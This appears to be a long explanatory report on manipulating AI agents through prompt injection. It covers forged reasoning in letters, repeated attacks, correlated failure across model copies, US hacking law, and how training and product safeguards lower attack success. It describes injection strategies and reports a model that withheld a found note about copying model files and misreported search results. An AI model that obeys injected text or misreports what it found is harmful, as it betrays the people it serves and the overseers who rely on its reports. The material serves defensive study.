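He could trick a caseworker into revealing her password, log in as her, and tell the assistant that he has agreed to an exception. Or he could write a letter with a passage that imitates the assistant's working notes and concludes that the March payment doesn't count. A genuine caseworker then asks the assistant to go through the post.

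| Step | With the stolen password | With the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The login compares the password with its record and returns a match. The office takes this as proof that the caseworker is present, which is false. | No identity check runs, because anyone may write to the office. A virus scan finds nothing, correctly. |
| Request to the assistant | The software checks that a logged-in caseworker sent the request and returns yes, which is false. | The same check returns yes, which is true. |
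| Labelling | The software labels the applicant's words as a user's message, which gives them a caseworker's authority. | The software labels the letter as a document, correctly. |
| Case file | The system checks whether the assistant may open the file for this caseworker and returns yes. | The same check returns yes. |
| Decision | No check runs. The model grants the exception, as a caseworker may instruct it to do. | No check runs. The model treats the forged notes as its own reasoning and ignores the March payment. |
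| Payment | The payment system checks that the request comes from the assistant's account, that the case is open and that the amount is under £500. It returns yes each time. | The same three checks return yes. |

With the stolen password, the login wrongly identifies the applicant as a caseworker, and everything after that follows from this error, though the model itself behaves as the office would want. With the letter, every check that runs gives the correct result, but none tests whether the office's rules allow the payment, because the office left that decision to the model.

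The office could build part of this decision into the payment system. A few lines of code could check for an earlier cooker payment and block a second one unless a caseworker had recorded an exception. That would stop this letter from working, but not one that falsely claimed the applicant's fridge had broken.

### Comparing the failures

| | Stolen password | SQL injection | Manipulation of a model |
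|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker breaches | The link between an account and its owner | The boundary between data and commands in a program | No permission check, but the judgement that the organisation left to the model |
| Skill needed | Enough to deceive one person, or money for a leaked password | Some knowledge of SQL, or a ready-made tool | Sometimes only ordinary writing, but much more when other safeguards surround the model |
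| Repeatability | Works until someone changes the password | Works until someone corrects the code | Works some of the time |
| Repair | A new password | A parameterised query | Further training, filters or narrower permissions, none of which rules out every other wording |
| Traces in logs | Perhaps a login from an unusual place or at an unusual hour | Odd characters in requests, and database errors | Permitted actions by genuine accounts, and the manipulative text if someone kept it |
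| Spread | One account | Every copy of the faulty program | Potentially every agent that uses the same model |

The skill needed for manipulation varies widely. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), even bloggers can develop working jailbreaks and keep them up to date, while building defences takes substantial effort. The paper cites a four-word order to disregard earlier instructions, which reportedly defeated any system prompt on OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 to July 2024. It probably didn't work on every prompt, but it clearly took no technical knowledge. EchoLeak took much more technical knowledge, because its discoverers also needed conventional hacking skills to get past Microsoft's other safeguards.

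An SQL injection will keep working until someone changes the program, but a manipulative letter may work once and then fail, partly because models usually choose among likely tokens at random. Attackers can make up for this unreliability by trying repeatedly. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 (since replaced), cited by Narisetty and colleagues, attacks on programming agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. The benefits office would notice a hundred letters from one applicant. But someone who plants text on a popular website may get a hundred attempts from a hundred different agents, and no organisation would see more than one.

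SQL injection was slow to fix too, even though the cure is simple. David C writes that the attacks, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare on websites. He fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection. An organisation that discovers an injection can block that wording, but attackers can keep rephrasing it. The organisation can usually limit the damage faster than it can fix the model. The benefits office, for instance, could lower its assistant's payment limit from £500 to £50 the same day.

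A manipulated agent's logs may show nothing unusual, because the right accounts performed permitted actions. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece, argues that many serious AI failures go unnoticed because they resemble ordinary operation, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. He also suggests watching for failed tool requests, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack.

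With a complete log, investigators could run the model again on the same input, with and without the suspicious passage, and compare how often it makes the payment. They couldn't do this with a human clerk, because they couldn't recreate his state of mind at the time of the fraud. The test would require the office to have kept the letter and to still have access to the same version of the model, and repeated runs would give only a probability that the passage caused the payment.

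### Correlated failure across copies

Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a message that manipulates one is more likely to work on the others. A fraudster who deceives a human clerk, by contrast, has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious.

Suppose a fraudster sends the same letter to n offices, each of which has a probability p of paying. The expected number of payments is np, whether or not the offices' decisions are related. If the correlation between any two offices' decisions is ρ, the variance in the number of payments is

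n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

With 100 offices and p = 5%, if 100 clerks decide independently, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 2, so they will usually make between one and nine payments. If 100 copies of a model always make the same decision, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 22. There is a 5% chance that every office pays; otherwise none does. The average loss is five payments in both cases, but only the copies carry a realistic risk of losing all 100.

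Real agents fall in between, because their system prompts and documents differ and their models' outputs are partly random. When Zscaler tested its agent with 26 models, only four paid for the fake licence key, which suggests that using a variety of models could limit the damage from a single attack. But fake reasoning worked on models from several developers, so buying from a different supplier may give only partial protection.

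The calculation also treats p as fixed. A fraudster with access to the same model could try out hundreds of letters in private, which he couldn't do with the clerk, and send only the one that works best. He might not know the office's system prompt, however.

A fault in ordinary software is also present in every copy, so in that respect manipulating a model is more like exploiting a software fault than deceiving an employee. Shared software can be easier to repair too. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so its customers did not each have to install an update.

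### Objections to treating manipulation as a new problem

Many security researchers regard prompt injection as an old kind of fault that still needs a systems solution. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares it with attacks in which processors ran data as code. Hardware designers dealt with these by marking regions of memory that the processor must never run, so it did not have to recognise malicious code. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside a model, and proposes using ordinary software around the model to limit what the model can do.

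This comparison explains why better detection alone is unlikely to solve the problem. However, the paper also notes that agents, unlike older programs, often need to follow instructions they find while working, such as those in a skill or a tool description. Web browsers face a similar problem when they load scripts from other sites, and they manage it by checking the address each script came from and limiting what it can do. For an agent, the source of an instruction is harder to establish, and the limits on new instructions are either missing or depend on the model's training. A systems solution also would not determine which £180 payments are deserved.

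Another view is that excessive permissions cause most of the damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven attacks on real products by the security principles involved. Its summary lists a violation of least privilege in six of them, and its discussion of a seventh also mentions one. In one case, an instruction hidden in a code file made Claude Code read secret keys and send them out with the network command ping. Anthropic required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but had mistakenly let ping run without it.

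Narrower permissions would have limited the harm in that case, and organisations can usually change permissions more easily than a model. But the researchers chose the eleven attacks themselves, so six or seven out of eleven doesn't show what share of all damage comes from excessive permissions. In all eleven, information also went somewhere it should not have. An email assistant has to read both private messages and messages from strangers, so even one with no unnecessary permissions can handle secrets and hostile text together.

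*Ignore Prior Instructions*, by Khanna, quotes a statement in which OpenAI compares prompt injection to "scams and social engineering on the web". Organisations don't expect a technical fix that stops their staff being deceived, and they accept some losses from it. The comparison fits manipulation through false premises well, since a human official can also believe a false claim about a broken cooker.

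The comparison with fraud fits role confusion less well. A clerk might believe a forged memo, but he would not mistake a paragraph in an applicant's letter for his own thoughts. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, absurd fake reasoning worked almost as well as plausible fake reasoning, which would be strange if the victim were a person. An organisation that relies on its experience with fraud may therefore prepare its agents for convincing lies but overlook text that would not convince a person.

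### How ordinary access control also fails

Access control can also fail by chance. A thief who gets three attempts to guess a random four-digit bank PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. The bank can calculate this chance in advance and lower it by adding digits, and the thief can't raise it by choosing his words well. In practice the chance is higher when people choose their own PINs, because many pick obvious numbers.

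People cause many of the other failures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the "human weak link" among its security principles. A user may approve a request without understanding it, an administrator may grant too many permissions, and a programmer may introduce a bug into the component meant to check every request. The compiler at Tymshare became dangerous because of a permissions change that must have seemed reasonable at the time. At xAI, an employee was able to skip the required review and change Grok's system prompt.

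An organisation should therefore compare a manipulable agent with the staff and software it would otherwise use, including their mistakes, rather than with a perfect access-control system. The agent's risk is harder to measure, because an organisation can often calculate or bound the risk of someone guessing a random PIN but has to estimate a model's risk of being manipulated from the attacks that testers happened to try.

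### Whether manipulation is unauthorised access under US law

If the benefits office were American, the applicant who logged in with a stolen password would almost certainly have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Among other things, the Act prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. It allows both prosecutions and civil lawsuits.

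The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a police database for information to sell, which was not a purpose he was allowed to use it for. The Court ruled six to three that misusing access in this way does not violate the Act, according to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. It described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system or a particular area of it. By this reasoning, a caseworker who is allowed to look up addresses and invents a fraud check to get one from the assistant probably wouldn't violate this part of the Act, though he might break other laws. The Court did not say that only technical barriers count as gates, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025).

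*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) applies the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to prompt injection. The easy case is someone who has no right to use a model but gets in and extracts information, because the access itself is unauthorised. The hard case is someone with an ordinary account on a public chatbot who gets it to reveal its system prompt or private training data. Whether that exceeds authorised access depends on what counts as an "area" of a language model, and *Van Buren* discusses only simple examples such as files, folders and databases.

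Albert and colleagues find support for two readings of *Van Buren*. Some passages in the ruling suggest that a person must enter a forbidden area. A user who only types into the chat box hasn't done so, and is like a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages suggest that obtaining information from a forbidden area is enough, in which case the same user might be liable. Albert and colleagues conclude that there is a reasonable case for treating both direct and indirect injections as violations, but that courts could read the Act more narrowly. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the narrower view that misusing a site to which one has lawful access does not violate the Act after *Van Buren*.

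Indirect injections are even harder to fit into the Act. The attacker writes an email or a web page, and a user's AI agent reads it. If anyone exceeds authorised access, it appears to be the user, who didn't intend to. A court could treat the user as the attacker's unwitting instrument, but Albert and colleagues call this a novel theory that courts might not accept.

Another provision covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and in doing so intentionally damages a computer. It doesn't require unauthorised access, so the boundaries between areas of a model don't matter. Courts have generally held that revealing confidential information is not damage. An injection that disrupted a service or corrupted its answers to other users would be more likely to count as damage.

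Applying this provision to ordinary English could also conflict with the right to free speech. The closest precedent Albert and colleagues found was a dispute between the Boston area's transit authority and MIT students who planned a conference talk on riding the subway for free. The authority argued that the talk itself would transmit damaging information. At a 2008 hearing, the judge suggested that "information" should have a more technical meaning in this provision, since it appears alongside "program", "code" and "command". The case settled before he could develop the point in an opinion.

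The argument for treating SQL injection as unauthorised access is stronger, even though an attacker can also do it by typing into a public form. Khanna cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who considers SQL injection illegal because it violates shared norms about the proper way to reach information on a server. That argument does not apply well to a chatbot, whose users are supposed to type whatever they like in ordinary language.

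AI companies have argued in court for a broad view of unauthorised access. In 2024, OpenAI claimed in a legal filing that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, over "dozens" of prompt injections that it said were meant to reveal how its system worked. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), the complaint also alleged that Pathway had stolen credentials and impersonated a medical provider. A court could therefore have found unauthorised access without deciding whether the prompts alone were enough.

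The court never had to decide, because OpenEvidence dropped the case after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). Judge Richard Stearns has since allowed a computer-fraud claim against Doximity to proceed (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*). The ruling does not establish that Doximity broke the law.

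A federal appeals court has considered who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it, in a dispute that did not involve manipulation. Comet, made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that shops on Amazon from inside customers' accounts. Amazon objected, and in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that Amazon was likely to win under the CFAA and a similar California law (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned that order. It reasoned that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), so the person who accessed Amazon's computers was the user.

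If other courts applied this reasoning to indirect injection, it could help attackers, because the person accessing the computer would again be the innocent user. But the Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to the facts before it, and expressly declined to establish a new legal regime for AI agents. It did not have to consider an agent acting against its user's wishes.

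Khanna proposes amending the CFAA so that exceeding authorised access includes making an authorised system act outside its user's objectives. This would cover the EchoLeak email, but it could also cover a website owner who hides text on her own pages to confuse AI agents that ignore her request to stay away. He also proposes holding organisations that deploy agents liable for negligence if they fail to take reasonable precautions. In a precedent involving SQL injection, the clothing company Guess settled charges in 2003 by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, that it had failed to protect customers' data adequately against such attacks.

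## How training lowers the success of attacks, and how the remaining risk is measured

A court deciding whether an organisation took reasonable precautions against manipulation would need to know how well the available precautions work. Developers rely mainly on training, in which they expose a model to manipulative text and reward it for continuing its task. The attack success rates they publish have fallen a long way since 2025. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have published rates of 0.05% and 20% for the same model, so each rate has to be read alongside the details of its test.

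### Teaching a model which instructions take priority

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text from tools. Using examples with instructions at different levels, the training rewards the model for following lower-level instructions that are compatible with the higher ones and for ignoring those that conflict. If a caseworker asks the benefits office's assistant to reply in Welsh, it should do so, because nothing in the system prompt forbids it. If the caseworker tells it to skip the case file, it should still check the file if the system prompt requires that. The assistant should not obey any instruction in an applicant's letter.

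OpenAI built this ranking into gpt-oss-20b. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that model against two automated programs that repeatedly rewrote an injection based on the agent's responses. One program succeeded on 50% of the 40 tasks and the other on 92.5%, with up to about 250 attempts per task.

These rates are not estimates of everyday risk. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against a different, unprotected model. But the result shows that a persistent attacker can still succeed against a model with hierarchy training. One likely reason is role confusion, in which the model mistakes an injected order for its user's words, so ranking instructions by source gives limited protection.

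### Marking outside text as data

Developers can also mark outside text without changing the model. In a method called spotlighting, the software puts markers around a web page or letter, and developers state in the prompt that everything between the markers is data. Another method, called sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's.

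He and colleagues tested spotlighting and sandwiching on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with five kinds of pre-written injection. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on average. Spotlighting reduced this to 29.1% and sandwiching to 17.1%. Spotlighting made almost no difference against injections that forged the labels of a conversation (45.7%, compared with 46.2% without it), and the success rate of one other kind rose slightly.

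Clear markers helped GPT-4 much more in the separation tests by Zverev and colleagues. But GPT-4 is far more capable than Qwen3-4B, and the misplaced questions in those tests were not written to get past the markers. An attacker can write text that appears to close the marked passage and start a new instruction.

### Training on successful attacks

In adversarial training, testers known as a red team attack the developer's own model and keep every injection that succeeds. The developer then trains the model to resist those injections.

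One way to do this is by imitation. The developer records what the model does on a clean version of a task, then trains it to do the same when the input also contains an injection. The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the attacked task itself and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. He and colleagues write the usual reward as

reward = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the model completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a letter asks for £180 for a cooker and also contains a hidden order to send the applicant's file to a stranger. The assistant earns the reward only if it deals with the cooker request and ignores the hidden order. Refusing to touch the letter earns nothing, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

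An assistant that stops halfway gets the same zero reward as one that sends the file, even though the two mistakes need different corrections. The reward also doesn't indicate which words or actions caused the failure.

Both methods can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Before adversarial training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of a set of tasks that contained no attacks. After training on one collection of attacks, it completed 29.9% when trained with reinforcement learning and 15.5% when trained with imitation. He and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model to abandon a task whenever its input contains text phrased as a command, even if the text is harmless. Applicants to a benefits office often write such text, such as "please send the money by Friday".

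A model that has learned to ignore suspicious text might also fail to tell its user about it, which is a drawback if the user would want to know about an attack. Anthropic may have seen this side effect while testing early versions of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated settings. In one case, the model did not mention a note it had found about how to copy a model's files out of the company. In another, it misreported negative search results about Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic believes that its measures against prompt injection best explain both cases.

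### GPT-Red

Human testers can't write enough different attacks to train a large model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a language model that the company trained to write them. GPT‑Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defender models. Each practice scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. A defender earns one when it resists the attack and finishes its original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, because it does not want attackers to have the model's skills.

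OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from an earlier red-teaming competition, while human testers did so in 13%. OpenAI also says GPT-Red manipulated an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, after practising on a simulation of the agent. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

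OpenAI reports these results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6:

- It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000.
- It had one sixth as many failures on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the best OpenAI product of four months earlier.
- Attacks with fake reasoning, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, succeeded less than 10% of the time.
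- It resisted more than 97% of attacks on several benchmarks of indirect injection through developer tools and web browsing.

OpenAI also tested whether the model had become less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests, and found that its normal capabilities were unaffected. That is a better result than He and colleagues got from standard adversarial training on much smaller models.

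The 0.05% figure measures GPT-5.6's resistance to an attacker whose attacks it had trained on. OpenAI tested the model in new scenarios, but an attacker with different methods may succeed more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how GPT-5.6 Sol did on a benchmark of indirect injections written by human competitors. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and direct and indirect injections are different attacks, so these results don't contradict OpenAI's, but they show that a success rate measured with one attacker is a poor guide to how another would do.

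OpenAI doesn't present training as sufficient. It plans to keep using human and outside testers, other safeguards and live monitoring, and it reports that larger training runs continue to reveal new attacks that succeed against existing models. It doesn't give the failure rates behind the sixfold improvement, and nobody outside the company can repeat a test that requires GPT-Red.

### When a larger collection of attacks gives a weaker defence

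Developers sometimes advertise how many successful attacks they have trained their models on. A study by He and colleagues tested whether training on more of these attacks makes a model safer. It used two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train a language model to write injections and reward it when one works. On 560 practice tasks, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks that Qwen3-4B attempted and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

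The researchers trained fresh copies of the target model on each collection, then tested every copy on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, with three attacks that were not in the training data. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates. Its last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attack program.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
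|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet its collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four tests. Each test used only 40 tasks, so one task counts for 2.5 percentage points. The gap in the first row is sizeable, at 19 broken tasks against 11, but the other rows differ by only one or two tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it only weakly suggests that a larger collection makes the defence worse.

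He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. An attack program earns the same reward for reusing a trick as for finding a new one, so it tends to reuse whatever works. Both programs include a measure to encourage variety, but these measures are based on wording, not on the underlying trick. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the program could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

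To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, and merged similar descriptions into a list of strategies. One strategy is to claim that the user's task is finished and then assign a new one. Another is to present the attacker's order as an item on the agent's to-do list. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how well each program's list explained a set of attacks that the program had not produced. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds.

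PIPETTE uses the same score as part of its reward:

coverage reward = success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack)

A successful attack that only repeats known strategies gets almost nothing from this term, and a failed attack gets nothing however original it is. PIPETTE's score on the unseen attacks reached about 0.60. Its collection was also the largest, at 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence in every row of the table. So a large collection does no harm if it is varied. The researchers haven't compared the language model's scores with human judgements, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the difference.

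*AutoPI* (2026) cites another experiment that supports the same conclusion. When researchers added machine-written attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unseen kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The second half of PIPETTE changes how the model learns from the attacks. Before each action, the model has to check whether the latest outside text contains an instruction, and whether the action it plans serves the user's request. The researchers also replaced the single reward for a whole task with one that includes a score for each token. They can do this because they planted the injection and know exactly where it is. For each token the model writes, they calculate

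token score = log [ P(token, if told to ignore the injection) / P(token, if told to obey it) ]

The score is positive for words that fit an agent ignoring the attack and negative for words that fit an agent obeying it. The model therefore learns where it went wrong, which it could not learn from the outcome reward alone.

After this training, the more effective of the two adaptive programs succeeded on 10% of the 40 tasks on gpt-oss-20b, down from 92.5%, and on 5% on Qwen3.6-27B, down from 70%. Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9%. The method's developers produced these figures themselves. The attacking programs ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters, so a better-equipped attacker would probably succeed more often.

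### One attempt and many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares this formula with the November 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the best known of this kind. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these figures, which come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark covers agents that use many kinds of tools, not just programming agents.

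| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is close at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred, so the attempts can't all be independent and have the same chance of success. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably attacking a hard scenario.

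The figures closely fit a simple example in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The overall success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Other mixtures would fit too, and the real pattern is surely less tidy. But if something like this is true, the average doesn't match the risk in either kind of scenario. In a vulnerable scenario, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 54% of the time, and at least one of a hundred almost always would, while in a resistant scenario no attempt would ever succeed. An organisation can't tell from the published rate which kind of scenario its own system resembles.

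The system card for Opus 5 supports this explanation, because it reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In its browser test, each of 129 scenarios received ten attempts, and 3.7% of all attempts succeeded against the model alone. If every attempt had the same chance, about 40 scenarios should have had at least one success. Only 11 did, and in those 11 more than four in ten attempts succeeded. In its programming test, each of 40 scenarios received 200 attempts, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. With equal chances, 27 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did.

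So the success rate per attempt can be low even if the model fails nearly half the time in a few situations. A rate that sounds negligible can also be significant. Although only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, a persistent attacker still succeeded in a third of the programming scenarios.

At a success rate of 0.2%, a thousand malicious letters as effective as the attacks in the test would produce two successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The rate applies only to malicious letters, so an office also needs some idea of how many it receives.

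### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance. It is easy to run and repeat, and it allows a fair comparison between models, but a developer can train a model to resist the attacks in the test or similar ones. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the target.

He and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "adaptive" that researchers often mix up. An attacker may know how the defence works and design an attack around it, or may keep trying and learn from each response. Their own attack programs were adaptive only in the second sense and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE.

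Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models that He and colleagues trained with PIPETTE, while adaptive attacks reached a 10% success rate on gpt-oss-20b. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but adaptive attacks typically succeed more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. *AutoPI* gives the example of SecAlign, whose developers trained it on two simple kinds of attack and reported that it resisted stronger, unseen ones, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor.

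Adaptive attackers also vary in strength. Against gpt-oss-20b, one of the two programs succeeded almost twice as often as the other, although both used the same small model and had a similar number of attempts.

An attack success rate of zero can be temporary, even when the attacker is adaptive. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, using Shade, an adaptive attack system from Gray Swan. With reasoning turned on, the model resisted every attack, even when Shade had 200 attempts. Anthropic treated this as a sign that the test had become too easy and promised to develop stronger attacks. In February 2026 it reported on the next model, Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt on a system of this kind succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. These figures alone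 don't show whether the model had got worse or the attacks had got better.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harder to withstand than real attacks, because Shade can practise on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is fair for a stranger writing to a benefits office, but weaker for an attacker who can pay for access to the same model and rehearse in private, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the vending machine. The programming test is in one respect easier than a determined attack, because Shade learned its methods on earlier models and did not train against Opus 5.

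An average success rate can also hide a model's weakness to one technique. If a benchmark contains 20 techniques, and one always works against a model while the others never do, the average is 5%, yet an attacker who discovers that technique will always succeed. If the benchmark leaves that technique out, the measured rate is zero. *AutoPI* therefore recommends reporting both the average and the number of techniques that worked at least once.

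### The model alone and the finished product

Most people use a model inside a product that has its own safeguards. Anthropic uses probes that inspect the results tools return and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Some products also offer a setting called auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks tool requests it classifies as dangerous. With this setting on, an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

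Anthropic ran its browser test on the model alone and again with auto mode. These are the results with reasoning turned on:

| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

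Mythos 5 also had an attack success rate of zero with auto mode, although attacks succeeded in more than half of the scenarios when it had no safeguards. So the zero depends at least as much on the surrounding product as on the model's training. An organisation that builds its own agent with the same model should expect success rates closer to those for the model alone.

Safeguards are not always this effective. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic found that its old safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

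Detectors can also prevent an agent from finishing its task. PromptGuard, a detector that He and colleagues tested, discards any document it flags, along with the information the agent needed from it. Under the forged-label attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard let through only 0.24% of attacks, but the agent finished the user's task just 16% of the time. The model trained with PIPETTE let through 1.43% of attacks and finished the task 58% of the time.

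A full test report should therefore include how often the agent completed the user's task under attack. That number can also be misleading, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. With a rival defence called SecOPD, Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.5% of users' tasks under adaptive attack, slightly more than with PIPETTE, but it also carried out the attacker's task 30% of the time.

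### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5

Judging by the headline figures, Opus 5 is much harder to attack successfully than Opus 4.5. In November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% with ten. In July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen.

But these figures come from different tests. Both used attacks from public competitions run by Gray Swan, whose organisers kept attacks that worked on several models. The older benchmark covered several kinds of harm, including prohibited content and leaks of confidential information. Anthropic published one chart for indirect injections and another that added direct attacks and jailbreaks, which raised the attack success rate for every model. The Decoder doesn't specify which chart its figures come from. Anthropic has since retired the older benchmark because its models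 were scoring close to the maximum. The newer one contains only indirect injections, with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios.

Comparing results across tests can be misleading, as the programming tests show. With reasoning turned on and 200 attempts allowed, Shade broke Opus 4.5 in 10% of scenarios and Opus 5 in 13 of 40 (32.5%). Shade continually learns from earlier models, so it is more likely that Shade improved between the two tests than that the newer model is three times as vulnerable.

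Comparisons within a single test are sounder, and they do show progress. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, under the same conditions:

| Test, with reasoning | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan injections, 1 attempt | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan injections, 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Programming, share of attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Operating a computer by screen, share of attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% |
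| Browser, share of attempts | 31.5% | 3.7% |

The fall is large in every row. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate among other developers' models in the Gray Swan test, at 16.5% for 15 attempts. That comparison slightly favours the competitors, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some. But the test uses fixed attacks from a competition that ended before Opus 5 came out, so nobody had tailored the attacks to that model.

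Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. The summary also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions, at least in some settings. In tests of programming and computer use without the usual safeguards, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models that Anthropic evaluated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists the improved resistance to injection among the model's strengths. That improvement doesn't show that the model is harder to manipulate in general, because resisting instructions injected by a third party and refusing a harmful user's requests are separate properties, and a developer can improve one while the other gets worse.

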